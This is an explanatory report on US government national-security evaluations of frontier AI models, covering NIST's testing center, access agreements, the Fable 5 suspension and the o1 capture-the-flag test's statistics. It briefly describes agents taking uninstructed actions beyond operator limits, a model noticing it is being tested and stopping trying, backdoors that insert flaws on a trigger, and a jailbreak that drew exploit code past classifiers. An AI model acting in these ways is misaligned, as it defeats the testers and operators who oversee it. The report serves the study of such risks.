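# Government evaluation of advanced AI for national-security risks and the role of unclassified testing by standards bodies

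## What the government tests for, and which bodies do it

Governments test the most capable AI models for abilities that could help someone break into computer networks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In the United States, a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency of the Department of Commerce, leads the unclassified testing. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy handle the classified part. The first government units for this work date from late 2023, and the American one has had three names since.

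Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gives the new term the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, according to the full text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that this definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. The term "SI" in a government text therefore doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

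### Frontier models and capability evaluations

A model is a trained program made up of a very large set of numbers, called weights. A company's computers adjust the weights using text, code and images until the program can answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks with tools. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and which models qualify changes every few months. Private companies, referred to here as developers, train nearly all of them.

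The abilities of an advanced AI model emerge from training rather than being individually programmed, and they often emerge together. A model that has become good at writing software has usually also become better at finding flaws in it. Developers and governments therefore learn what a model can do by testing it after training.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it usually does or is allowed to do. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them, so a tester who meets a refusal learns about the safeguards but not about what the model knows. Users also find wordings that get past the safeguards, and a thief who stole the model's weights could remove the safeguards. For this reason, developers frequently give the government versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements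 With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

A 2026 chemistry test shows the difference between AI models' capability and their behavior. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company Scale AI worked with the NIST center on DualChem, a benchmark (a standardized test for AI) of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested answered about 50% of these dual-use questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also examined the models' behavior and found that they mostly answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous. A developer can alter that behavior with more training or a better filter.

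Neither result shows that anyone could make a chemical weapon with a model's help. A more telling measure of that risk is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with their other resources, such as textbooks and a search engine. A model that reproduces what any university library holds can score well on written questions but give very little uplift. The method for measuring uplift is still unsettled. The NIST center did not release its draft on the subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until November 2026.

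### The risks

In the cyber case, an attacker gives a model the code of a program that many hospitals run. The model finds a flaw unknown to the program's maker and writes software to exploit it. Skilled people already do this. The worry is that a model could do it faster and in many places at once, or for people without that skill. The hospitals' security staff would want the same ability, to find the flaw first. This risk allows the most realistic tests of any, because an evaluator can let the model attack a copy of a real system on an isolated network.

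Evaluators cannot directly test whether a model would help someone with a little laboratory training grow a dangerous virus. Such a person might fail at one step, describe the failure to the model, and get the correction an experienced virologist would have given. Testing this directly would require a real pathogen and a real amateur, so evaluators use proxy tasks, which are harmless or publishable tasks chosen because success at them indicates ability at the dangerous one. Chemical weapons raise the same difficulty. The concern there is that a model could help a small group work around the controls on the usual ingredients of a nerve agent.

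For nuclear weapons, the example is a model that helps an engineer in a state's weapons program calculate how a design would behave, which nuclear powers keep secret. The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which advice alone does not supply, so a government could more plausibly benefit than a lone criminal.

Foreign models pose a different danger, to their users. In a hypothetical case, an American company builds its product on a free Chinese model that writes sound code, except that it inserts a security flaw whenever a request mentions a certain agency. This is a backdoor, a behavior that someone has planted in a model and that only a particular trigger brings out. The NIST center is responsible for assessing adversaries' systems for backdoors. It has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) that the Chinese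 company Z.ai released in June 2026. Backdoors are harder to test for than abilities because a tester who does not know the trigger can run thousands of trials without encountering it.

A more recent concern is that an AI agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) could, without any attacker or foreign power, take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that on 16 October 2026 NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling such an event, which they term an "SI control incident". Unlike in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, the computer system is the source of the problem rather than the target, and the evaluation itself may be what goes wrong.

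### Classified, unclassified and public

Classifying information means restricting it by law because its disclosure would damage national security. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, only the President, the Vice President, agency heads designated by the President, and officials to whom they delegate the power in writing can decide to classify information. Everyone else who works with classified material only copies its existing markings into new documents. The order sets three levels based on the harm officials expect from disclosure: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

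Those officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. If a developer's own tests show that its model is good at breaking into networks, the developer cannot classify that finding, and ordinarily neither can the government. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about their design from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, under the separate label of Restricted Data. A company that wrote its own thorough test of nuclear-weapon knowledge would be dealing with legally restricted information, which largely explains why the Department of Energy does most of the testing in this area.

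To see classified material, a person needs a security clearance, which the government grants if it decides after a background investigation that it can trust them with information at a given level. They must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information. The work must take place in an approved facility. For the most sensitive intelligence, this is a room with controlled entry and protection against eavesdropping, where staff leave their phones outside and use computers not connected to the public internet.

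Below these grades lies a large middle ground, and most of the NIST center's work falls within it.

| Label | Where it comes from | Who may see the material | What might carry it in AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The absence of any restriction | Anyone | A published report on a released model |
| Company-confidential | A company's own decision, backed by contracts and trade-secret law | People whom the company's agreements admit | The design of an unreleased model |
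| Controlled unclassified information | A law, regulation or government-wide policy that calls for protection | People with a lawful government purpose; no clearance needed | A developer's technical secrets, once an agency holds them |
| Confidential, Secret, Top Secret | An official with classification authority | Cleared people with a need to know | A comparison of a model's skill with an intelligence agency's own methods |
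| Restricted Data | The Atomic Energy Act | People with the matching clearance and a need to know | Questions that draw on real warhead design |

Two of the labels can be confusing. "Confidential" with a capital letter is the lowest level of classified information, while a company's confidential information is not classified. The government created the category of controlled unclassified information (CUI) in 2010 to replace the many different markings that agencies used. CUI ranges from tax records to details of critical infrastructure.

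An unclassified evaluation is one whose tasks, data and results people can handle without a clearance, though they need not be public. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets commits a crime. The test questions may also stay secret because, if developers could see them, their models could learn the answers in training and the score would no longer measure ability. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that this is one reason governments need their own tests.

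### What a standards body does

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its main work is measurement science, which involves working out what is being measured, how to get the same result twice, and how large the error is. The services listed on its website include instrument calibration, time signals, weights and measures, and standard reference materials, which are samples whose composition NIST has certified. A food laboratory can buy a jar of NIST peanut butter, measure the fat in it, and compare the result with the certified value to check its equipment. NIST also maintains the national database of known software vulnerabilities.

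Two teams that test the same AI model with different instructions, tools and computing budgets can get quite different scores, and there is not yet a certified value to check either score against. NIST treats this as a measurement problem like others it has worked on. In July 2026 it opened the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas using data exclusive to the program (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

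NIST does not regulate. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report published by La Nación, compares it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results, and sets safety standards that manufacturers must meet. NIST can measure and publish, but its guidelines for industry are voluntary, and it cannot order a developer to submit a model or hold back a release. Its documents become binding when someone else adopts them, for instance through a law that requires federal agencies to follow its security standards or a contract that requires a supplier to do so. No one has made them binding for frontier models. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up classified cyber testing but expressly created no licensing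 requirement.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Department of Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. Safety was central to the institute's purpose, and its May 2024 strategy held that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. National-security testing was one of its several tasks and became more important in October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25. A consortium of companies, universities and other groups formed alongside the institute and reached about 280 members, but FedScoop could find no public record of its meetings or accomplishments (*NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*).

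In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In its announcement, quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, his department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". It made the center industry's main government contact for testing and research. It also gave the center new competitive tasks, such as comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

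The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It is a policy agenda of nearly a hundred federal actions, in the description of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). It recommended that CAISI:

- evaluate frontier models for national-security risks together with their developers and with agencies expert in cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear and explosive threats;
- assess adversaries' systems for vulnerabilities, backdoors and malign influence, and track how widely foreign systems are in use;
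- examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions;
- build and keep up to date a stock of national-security tests, with the security agencies and research institutions;
- help write guidelines with which federal agencies could evaluate AI systems for themselves.

The first two items largely repeat the June mandate. The plan added White House backing for security testing, just after the word "safety" was dropped from the institute's name.

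The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was in use by 16 October 2026. The center's tasks changed little with the name. In the June 2025 version, which SSTI printed, the center was to work on voluntary standards with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, while the current version refers only to NIST staff. The current mandate, on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, directs CAISSI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to "lead unclassified evaluations of SI capabilities that may pose risks to national security". CAISSI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Nuclear weapons are not among the examples, which fits the legal status of nuclear information, although "such as" leaves the list open.

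The center has had three names, and its stated purpose has changed much more than its testing. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, Edwards reports, some of them on unreleased models, and it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships with developers to fit the new directives. The center is weaker as an institution. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press report in La Nación. In 2026 it lost one director within days of hiring him and the next after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also its acting director. Two former officials told the news agency that the center's staff were also asked to report informally to a White House office. That request has intensified an existing dispute over where such a center belongs.

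### The other bodies

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the military, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It leads the classified testing of models for cyber ability, and its Super Intelligence Security Center co-wrote the October 2026 practices on control incidents. The Department of Energy maintains the country's nuclear weapons through its national laboratories, so it has the staff and facilities to assess nuclear risks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems defend theirs. CISA runs few tests of models, but it needs the results because its partners are the likely victims of attacks.

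These agencies meet in the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the NIST center has chaired since it was founded in November 2024. Its first members included the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories. They agreed to develop tests and carry out risk assessments together. The taskforce continued after the change of administration, and by May 2026 people from more than ten agencies took part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

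The NIST center's closest counterpart abroad is the UK AI Security Institute, which also began in November 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute". It is part of the British government's science and technology department and has an annual budget about eight times the American center's.

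## How government testers get access to unreleased models

No federal statute requires American developers to show the government a model before releasing it. The NIST center has access to unreleased models because developers have agreed to provide them. What its testers can learn depends on which version a developer provides, when, and on what terms.

### The agreements

The center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Each is a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of what two parties intend to do. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda provide for access to major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S.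 AI Safety Institute*, describes them as not legally binding, which would mean the institute could not have used its agreement with OpenAI to make the company share a model before releasing it.

NIST can also use a more formal agreement, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). A 1986 law allows federal laboratories to sign CRADAs with outside partners and sets rules on inventions and the confidentiality of results. The center has signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for secure computation between organizations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remain less formal. In May 2026 a spokesperson described those partnerships as "ongoing" under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

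On 5 May 2026 the center announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated the older two. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* doesn't specify whether the new agreements are also memoranda. NIST's emphasis had changed since 2024, when it wrote about safety research and promised to give the companies suggestions, prepared with the British institute, for making their models safer. In 2026 it wrote about national security and "the state of international AI competition", did not mention the British institute, and said the agreements support testing in classified environments.

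NIST's count of more than 40 completed evaluations comes from the same announcement. The total appears to include post-release assessments and other research, so it does not show how many models the center evaluated before release. Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

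Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five signatories as every major frontier developer in the United States. Neither NIST announcement names any Chinese developer, or Meta or Amazon, though both train large general-purpose models. The center can test Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 without anyone's consent, but only after the weights are public, which is too late for a warning to affect the release.

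Microsoft has described its agreement in more detail than NIST has. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes plans to work with the center on adversarial assessments, which look for unexpected behavior, routes to misuse and ways a system can fail. Microsoft and the center will build shared datasets and procedures for these assessments. Microsoft says it is involving the government because such testing needs national-security expertise that companies don't have. The center's staff should learn a good deal about how Microsoft's systems work, but a dataset that Microsoft helped to build would be less useful as a surprise test of Microsoft's own models.

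### From the model's arrival to the end of testing

NIST's announcements set no minimum time for testing before release, although Executive Order 14409 separately asks developers for up to 30 days with the models most capable of cyberattack. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* places the US government's work on the model's safeguards only "in the weeks leading up to the launch". Testers who receive a model early may be measuring a weaker version than the public will get, because developers often keep training and adjusting it until shortly before release. But late access leaves testers little time to find a problem and the developer little time to fix it.

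The usual way to access a frontier model is through an application programming interface (API). The testers' software sends a question or task over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back the answer, so the weights never leave the company. NIST's announcements do not state whether the center always works this way, and they do not mention weights or the model's reasoning text. NIST's most specific statement about access is that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes do not.

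Classified testing cannot use an ordinary API, because the testers would be sending classified questions to a company's servers. The model has to run on a government network or company system that the government has approved for classified work. The 2026 agreements allow for testing in classified settings, but NIST has not said which arrangement it uses.

A developer that signs with the center also opens its model to other agencies. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part and that they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The developer's own staff may also take part. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and to provide significant computing power. Both should improve elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. The staff should help because the people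 who trained a model usually know best how to get good work out of it, but they may also learn what is in the tests.

After testing, the center reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to do. NIST hopes this will lead to "voluntary product improvements", and there is some evidence that it does. According to NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of security fixes that followed the center's work on their systems with the British institute.

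### What each level of access lets testers conclude

| What testers receive | What they can conclude | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The released version, through the public interface | What an ordinary user can get from the product | Abilities behind the refusals and filters |
| A reduced-safeguard model | What the model can do, if the testers work hard enough at elicitation | How well the released version's safeguards hold |
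| The safeguards, with information about their design | How much effort it takes to get around them | What an attacker would gain by succeeding |
| The model's reasoning text | Why an attempt failed, and whether the model noticed that it was in a test | Anything that influenced the answer but does not appear in the text |
| The weights | Whether further training brings out more ability, and what someone who stole the model could do | How the finished product behaves, if its filters are separate programs |

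Anthropic's June 2026 models illustrate what testers would miss if they had only the publicly released version. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive security work. The company claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It released Fable 5 publicly with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Since Fable 5 returned on 1 July, blocked requests have gone to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

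If a tester gave Fable 5 a hundred hacking tasks through the public interface, the classifiers would block many of them and Opus 4.8 would answer those instead. The score would partly measure Opus, and the tester could conclude that Fable was hardly better at hacking than Opus, even though the ability would still be in Fable's weights.

Testing only Mythos 5 would show how dangerous the model is, but not how well Fable's classifiers contain that danger. Testers need the model both with and without its safeguards to judge what the public can do with it. Anthropic has promised to supply both the model and its safeguards for any future model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security.

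Even when the safeguards are off, a failed test can make a model look less capable than it is, and reasoning text helps testers catch this. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. If a model fails to break into a practice network, the full text might show that it had found the right flaw and then mistyped an address. The tester would count that as a near miss and try again with better tools. The text might also show that the model recognized the exercise as a test and stopped trying.

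With the weights, testers can run a model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see the questions. They can also train it further to remove its refusals, as someone who stole the weights could. Developers have strong reasons to withhold the weights, because they are the product and every extra copy has to be guarded. Under its agreement with OpenMined, the center is still researching secure-computation software that could, in principle, let it test a company's model without the company seeing the questions or the center holding the weights.

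### How the law protects developers' secrets

An unreleased model's existence, release date, scores and filter design can all be trade secrets that competitors and investors would like to know. Once this information is in a federal agency's files, it falls under the Freedom of Information Act.

The act's exemption for confidential commercial information covers most of what a developer hands over. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Such an assurance in a memorandum therefore helps the developer even if the memorandum is unenforceable. Executive Order 12600 of 1987 generally requires an agency to notify the company before releasing such information. The company can then object and, if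 that fails, go to court.

The center's own findings are harder to protect. The exemption covers information that an agency obtains from a person or company, and a score that government scientists produced on a government test does not clearly fit that description. An agency could still withhold the score if it would reveal something the developer had supplied, or if another exemption applied, such as the one for classified information. The CRADA law lets a laboratory withhold results for up to five years if they would have counted as trade secrets had the company supplied them. A developer that signs an ordinary memorandum instead of a CRADA does not get this protection.

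Information could also leak without a formal request, because many people with the relevant expertise have worked for the developers or may do so later. Collin Burns, whom the center hired as director in 2026, had been a researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware, he gave up equity in Anthropic to take the job and lost the job after four days, with White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to the company. Executive Order 14409 calls for protection against insider risk and for limits on disclosure and on how the government may use what it receives. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in June 2026 that the details were still to be negotiated and advised developers to study them before taking part.

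### Whether voluntary access is reliable

A developer that has signed an agreement could still hold back its most dangerous model, deliver it too late for a proper test, or ignore the results. The temptation would be greatest with a very capable model, because it is worth the most to the developer, and the government also has the most reason to examine it. A voluntary scheme might therefore work well for years and then fail for the models that most need testing. The public record cannot show whether any developer has behaved this way, because NIST reports a total of more than 40 evaluations without a list of the models with the dates it received them.

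As far as public accounts show, nothing the government's own testers reported led it to suspend Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had notified officials several times that it planned to launch the model on 9 June, according to an Axios report quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #2*. Anthropic says that the US government, the British institute and private organizations tried to break the model's safeguards before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

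Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June. Its researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The next day the government issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

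The two sides disagree about how serious the finding was. David Sacks, the administration's former AI and crypto czar, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. In the company's own tests, every model, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a group of leading cybersecurity experts also argued that less powerful models had the same issue.

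The center's role in the model's return was clearer. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to CyberScoop, Lutnick wrote that his side had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

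Anthropic is the only public source for the center's verdict, and it had an obvious interest in it. If its account is accurate, the government's specialists thought well of the same safeguards whose failure had alarmed the White House. The gap was the lack of an agreed rule on which findings justify holding a model back, since voluntary access had already put the safeguards in front of government testers before launch. Anthropic makes a similar point about jailbreaks, and has started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

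Fable 5 offers little information about a developer that avoids the testers altogether. The agreements give the center no remedy against such a developer, and the center has no permanent basis in law because bills to provide one had not passed by May 2026. The government has other powers, as the June directive showed, but it would first have to learn that there was something to stop, and in June it learned this from Amazon two days after the public release.

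### Whether a company can refuse

Some observers worry that the scheme is too coercive. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in response to Executive Order 14409 that a government role in choosing who gets early access to models could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration.

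In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had declined to provide a version of its model without guardrails against its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website. The designation bars defense contractors from using Anthropic's technology. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also outlined a six-month phase-out of the company's tools across the government. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were unresolved in May.

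That dispute was about how the military could use the model, not about testing. Anthropic had agreed to testing in 2024 and agreed again, on new terms, while the lawsuits were under way. OpenAI, which had no such designation, also renegotiated its agreement, so Anthropic's signature is weak evidence that it acted under pressure. The two matters still overlap, because a model with its safeguards removed for testing is close to what the Pentagon had asked for and Anthropic had refused to supply. A company that hands over such a model has to trust the government to use it only for testing, and a non-binding memorandum would give the company little recourse if the government used it for something else.

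The events of June are stronger evidence of pressure. Anthropic promised earlier access, dedicated staff and computing power on the day the government lifted the export controls, after its newest models had been unavailable to most customers for more than two weeks. It presented the promises as a mix of existing practice and new proposals, and it may have wanted to make them anyway, but it was in a poor position to offer less. Sacks denied that the suspension was related to the Pentagon dispute. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said the experience had created a lack of trust. These accounts don't prove retaliation, but a company reading them would learn that its relations with officials can affect whether its product stays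 on sale.

OpenAI also came under pressure. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was "asked" to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes a "government-mandated preview" of GPT-5.6. The difference between asking and mandating was small, because the government had just taken Anthropic's models off the market.

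Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed ten days before the directive, states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorize mandatory licensing. But an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime" and said that companies "will not screw with the White House". The official added that other companies' models did not worry the administration because none surpassed Mythos. Developers of less capable models can therefore probably decline to share them with few consequences, but the most advanced developers, whose models the government most needs to test, probably cannot.

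Anthropic does not argue for a right to refuse. In its June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A memorandum that either side can ignore does not provide such a process, nor does an export-control letter without specifics.

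## How an unclassified evaluation is designed, run and scored

To test whether a model could help an attacker, an evaluator has to design tasks that a computer can score, then decide how strong the scores are as evidence. The test of OpenAI's model o1 in December 2024 is a useful example because the testers published their tasks and settings along with the scores. The American and British institutes, then abbreviated as US AISI and UK AISI (2024), each ran their own tests of o1's abilities in cyber operations, biology, and software and AI development. Newer models have long since surpassed o1, so its scores no longer show what the most capable models can do.

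### From a threat to a set of tasks

The evaluator first states who the attacker is, what they want to do, and at which step a model could help. The cyber part of the o1 test focused on an attacker who uses a model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them.

The usual proxy task for this is a capture-the-flag challenge, a format that comes from hacking competitions. The organizer hides a string of characters, called the flag, in a system with a weakness. The player must find and exploit the weakness to read the flag. A computer can mark the answer because it either matches the flag or doesn't.

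The American institute used Cybench, a public collection of 40 such challenges that Stanford researchers took from four professional-level competitions. The British institute used 47 challenges, 15 of them public and 32 written privately by experts. The institutes explain that public challenges come with a record of how well human competitors did. Private ones can follow a specific misuse scenario, and their solutions are less likely to be in a model's training data.

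Capture-the-flag challenges leave out much of what a real attacker does. The player knows there is a weakness to find, and usually nobody is defending the system. A criminal who breaks into a hospital has to choose a target, avoid detection, move from one machine to another, and perhaps trick an employee into giving up a password. The two institutes' list of skills that would need further tests includes all of these except choosing a target.

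The British challenges were also mostly easy. The institute graded them on a scale from 0 (no cybersecurity skills) to 6 (a well-resourced state). Most were at level 1 (a technical person with no security training) or level 2 (an apprentice with one to three years of experience). Only two reached level 4 (an expert), and none went higher. The test therefore provided no evidence about whether o1 would help an intelligence service.

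### Choosing a baseline

A score of 45% is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as human performance. Each Cybench challenge has a "first solve time", the time that the fastest team in the original competition needed to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. US AISI and UK AISI reported that o1 solved all 12 challenges with first solve times of up to 20 minutes, 6 of the 12 with times between 29 and 75 minutes, and none of the 16 with longer times.

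This roughly shows the limit of o1's ability, but the human times are a noisy measure. Teams differed in size, and the fastest team in a professional competition is not a typical attacker. A challenge might also take people a long time because it is tedious, which is less of an obstacle for a model.

Older models are the other baseline. The American institute ran the same challenges on OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o and on two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all already public. If an attacker can already use a model that is just as good, releasing another adds little danger. The comparison isn't completely fair, because the testers' software may suit one model better than another, and each model got the same number of attempts rather than the same budget.

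### Running the test

A language model only produces text, so testers build software that lets it act. In each step of the o1 test, the software sent the model a description of the task, a list of its tools, and a record of what it had done. The model replied with a command, which the software ran in a container, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. The software then added the output to the next message. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter, and a program for taking compiled software apart. Each attempt ended when the model submitted the flag or had sent 100 messages. Each model had ten attempts at every Cybench challenge.

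Much of the work went into elicitation. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers, so a naive test would have measured those faults instead of its hacking skill. US AISI and UK AISI describe how their staff dealt with this:

1. They ran trial tests on a separate "development set" of tasks and read the results for problems.
2. They adjusted the prompts and the virtual environments.
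3. They ran the full test and found that some problems remained.
4. They went back to the development set to make these rarer, then ran the full test again.

The separate set matters because testers who kept adjusting their software on the real tasks could fit it to those tasks, and the score would then overstate what the model could do on new ones.

Even with this work, such a score is closer to a minimum than a maximum estimate of what a model can do. The institutes had limited time with the models and spent far less on each task than paying a person to do it would have cost. They found that o1 was still solving additional challenges as it approached the 100-message limit, while the other models had leveled off more noticeably, so a higher limit might have widened o1's lead. The British institute said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities in the time it had.

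### Scoring and uncertainty

US AISI and UK AISI scored the Cybench challenges in two ways. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@10 is the share of challenges that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. Pass@10 is appropriate for modeling an attacker who can easily tell whether an attempt has worked and try again.

| Model | Pass@1 (± standard error) | Pass@10 (± standard error) |
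|---|---|---|
| o1 | 34.5% ± 7.1 | 45.0% ± 8.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.8% ± 6.9 | 35.0% ± 7.6 |
| o1-preview | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 35.0% ± 7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 26.2% ± 6.5 | 32.5% ± 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 21.0% ± 5.8 | 27.5% ± 7.1 |

The choice between the two measures can greatly change the result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts (pass@10) is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Pass@10 would be misleading for an attack in which the first failure alerts the defenders.

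The standard errors describe how much a score would vary if the testers had drawn a different 40 challenges of the same kind. For a score *p* on *N* challenges, each either solved or not, the institutes' formula comes to:

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / (*N* − 1) )

For o1 this is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or 8.0 percentage points.

If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of o1's 10-point lead over the best earlier models would be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 points. The 95% margin would be 1.96 times that, or just under 22 points. On that basis, o1 could be anywhere from 12 points worse to 32 points better, so the test would provide almost no evidence that it was better.

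But the samples were not independent, because every model attempted the same 40 challenges. A challenge that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others, so most of the luck in the choice of challenges affects both scores equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. In symbols, where *A* and *B* are the two models' results on a challenge:

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

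The covariance, which measures how much the two results rise and fall together, is large here. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the challenges on which two models differ. o1 solved 18 challenges, including every one that any earlier model had solved, and the two best earlier models solved 14 each. o1 therefore differed from each of those two on only four challenges, all of which o1 solved. The standard error of the gap falls to √(0.1 × 0.9 / 39), or 4.8 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error falls to about 9 points.

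That would put o1 just ahead, although four challenges are too few for this formula to be reliable. An exact calculation gives weaker evidence. If o1 and an earlier model were equally good, each challenge on which they differed would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of all four favoring the same model would be 2 × (½)⁴, or one in eight. The result therefore suggests, but does not establish, that o1 was better. Three of o1's 18 successes were on cryptography challenges that no earlier model had solved, and it solved one of those in only one of ten attempts.

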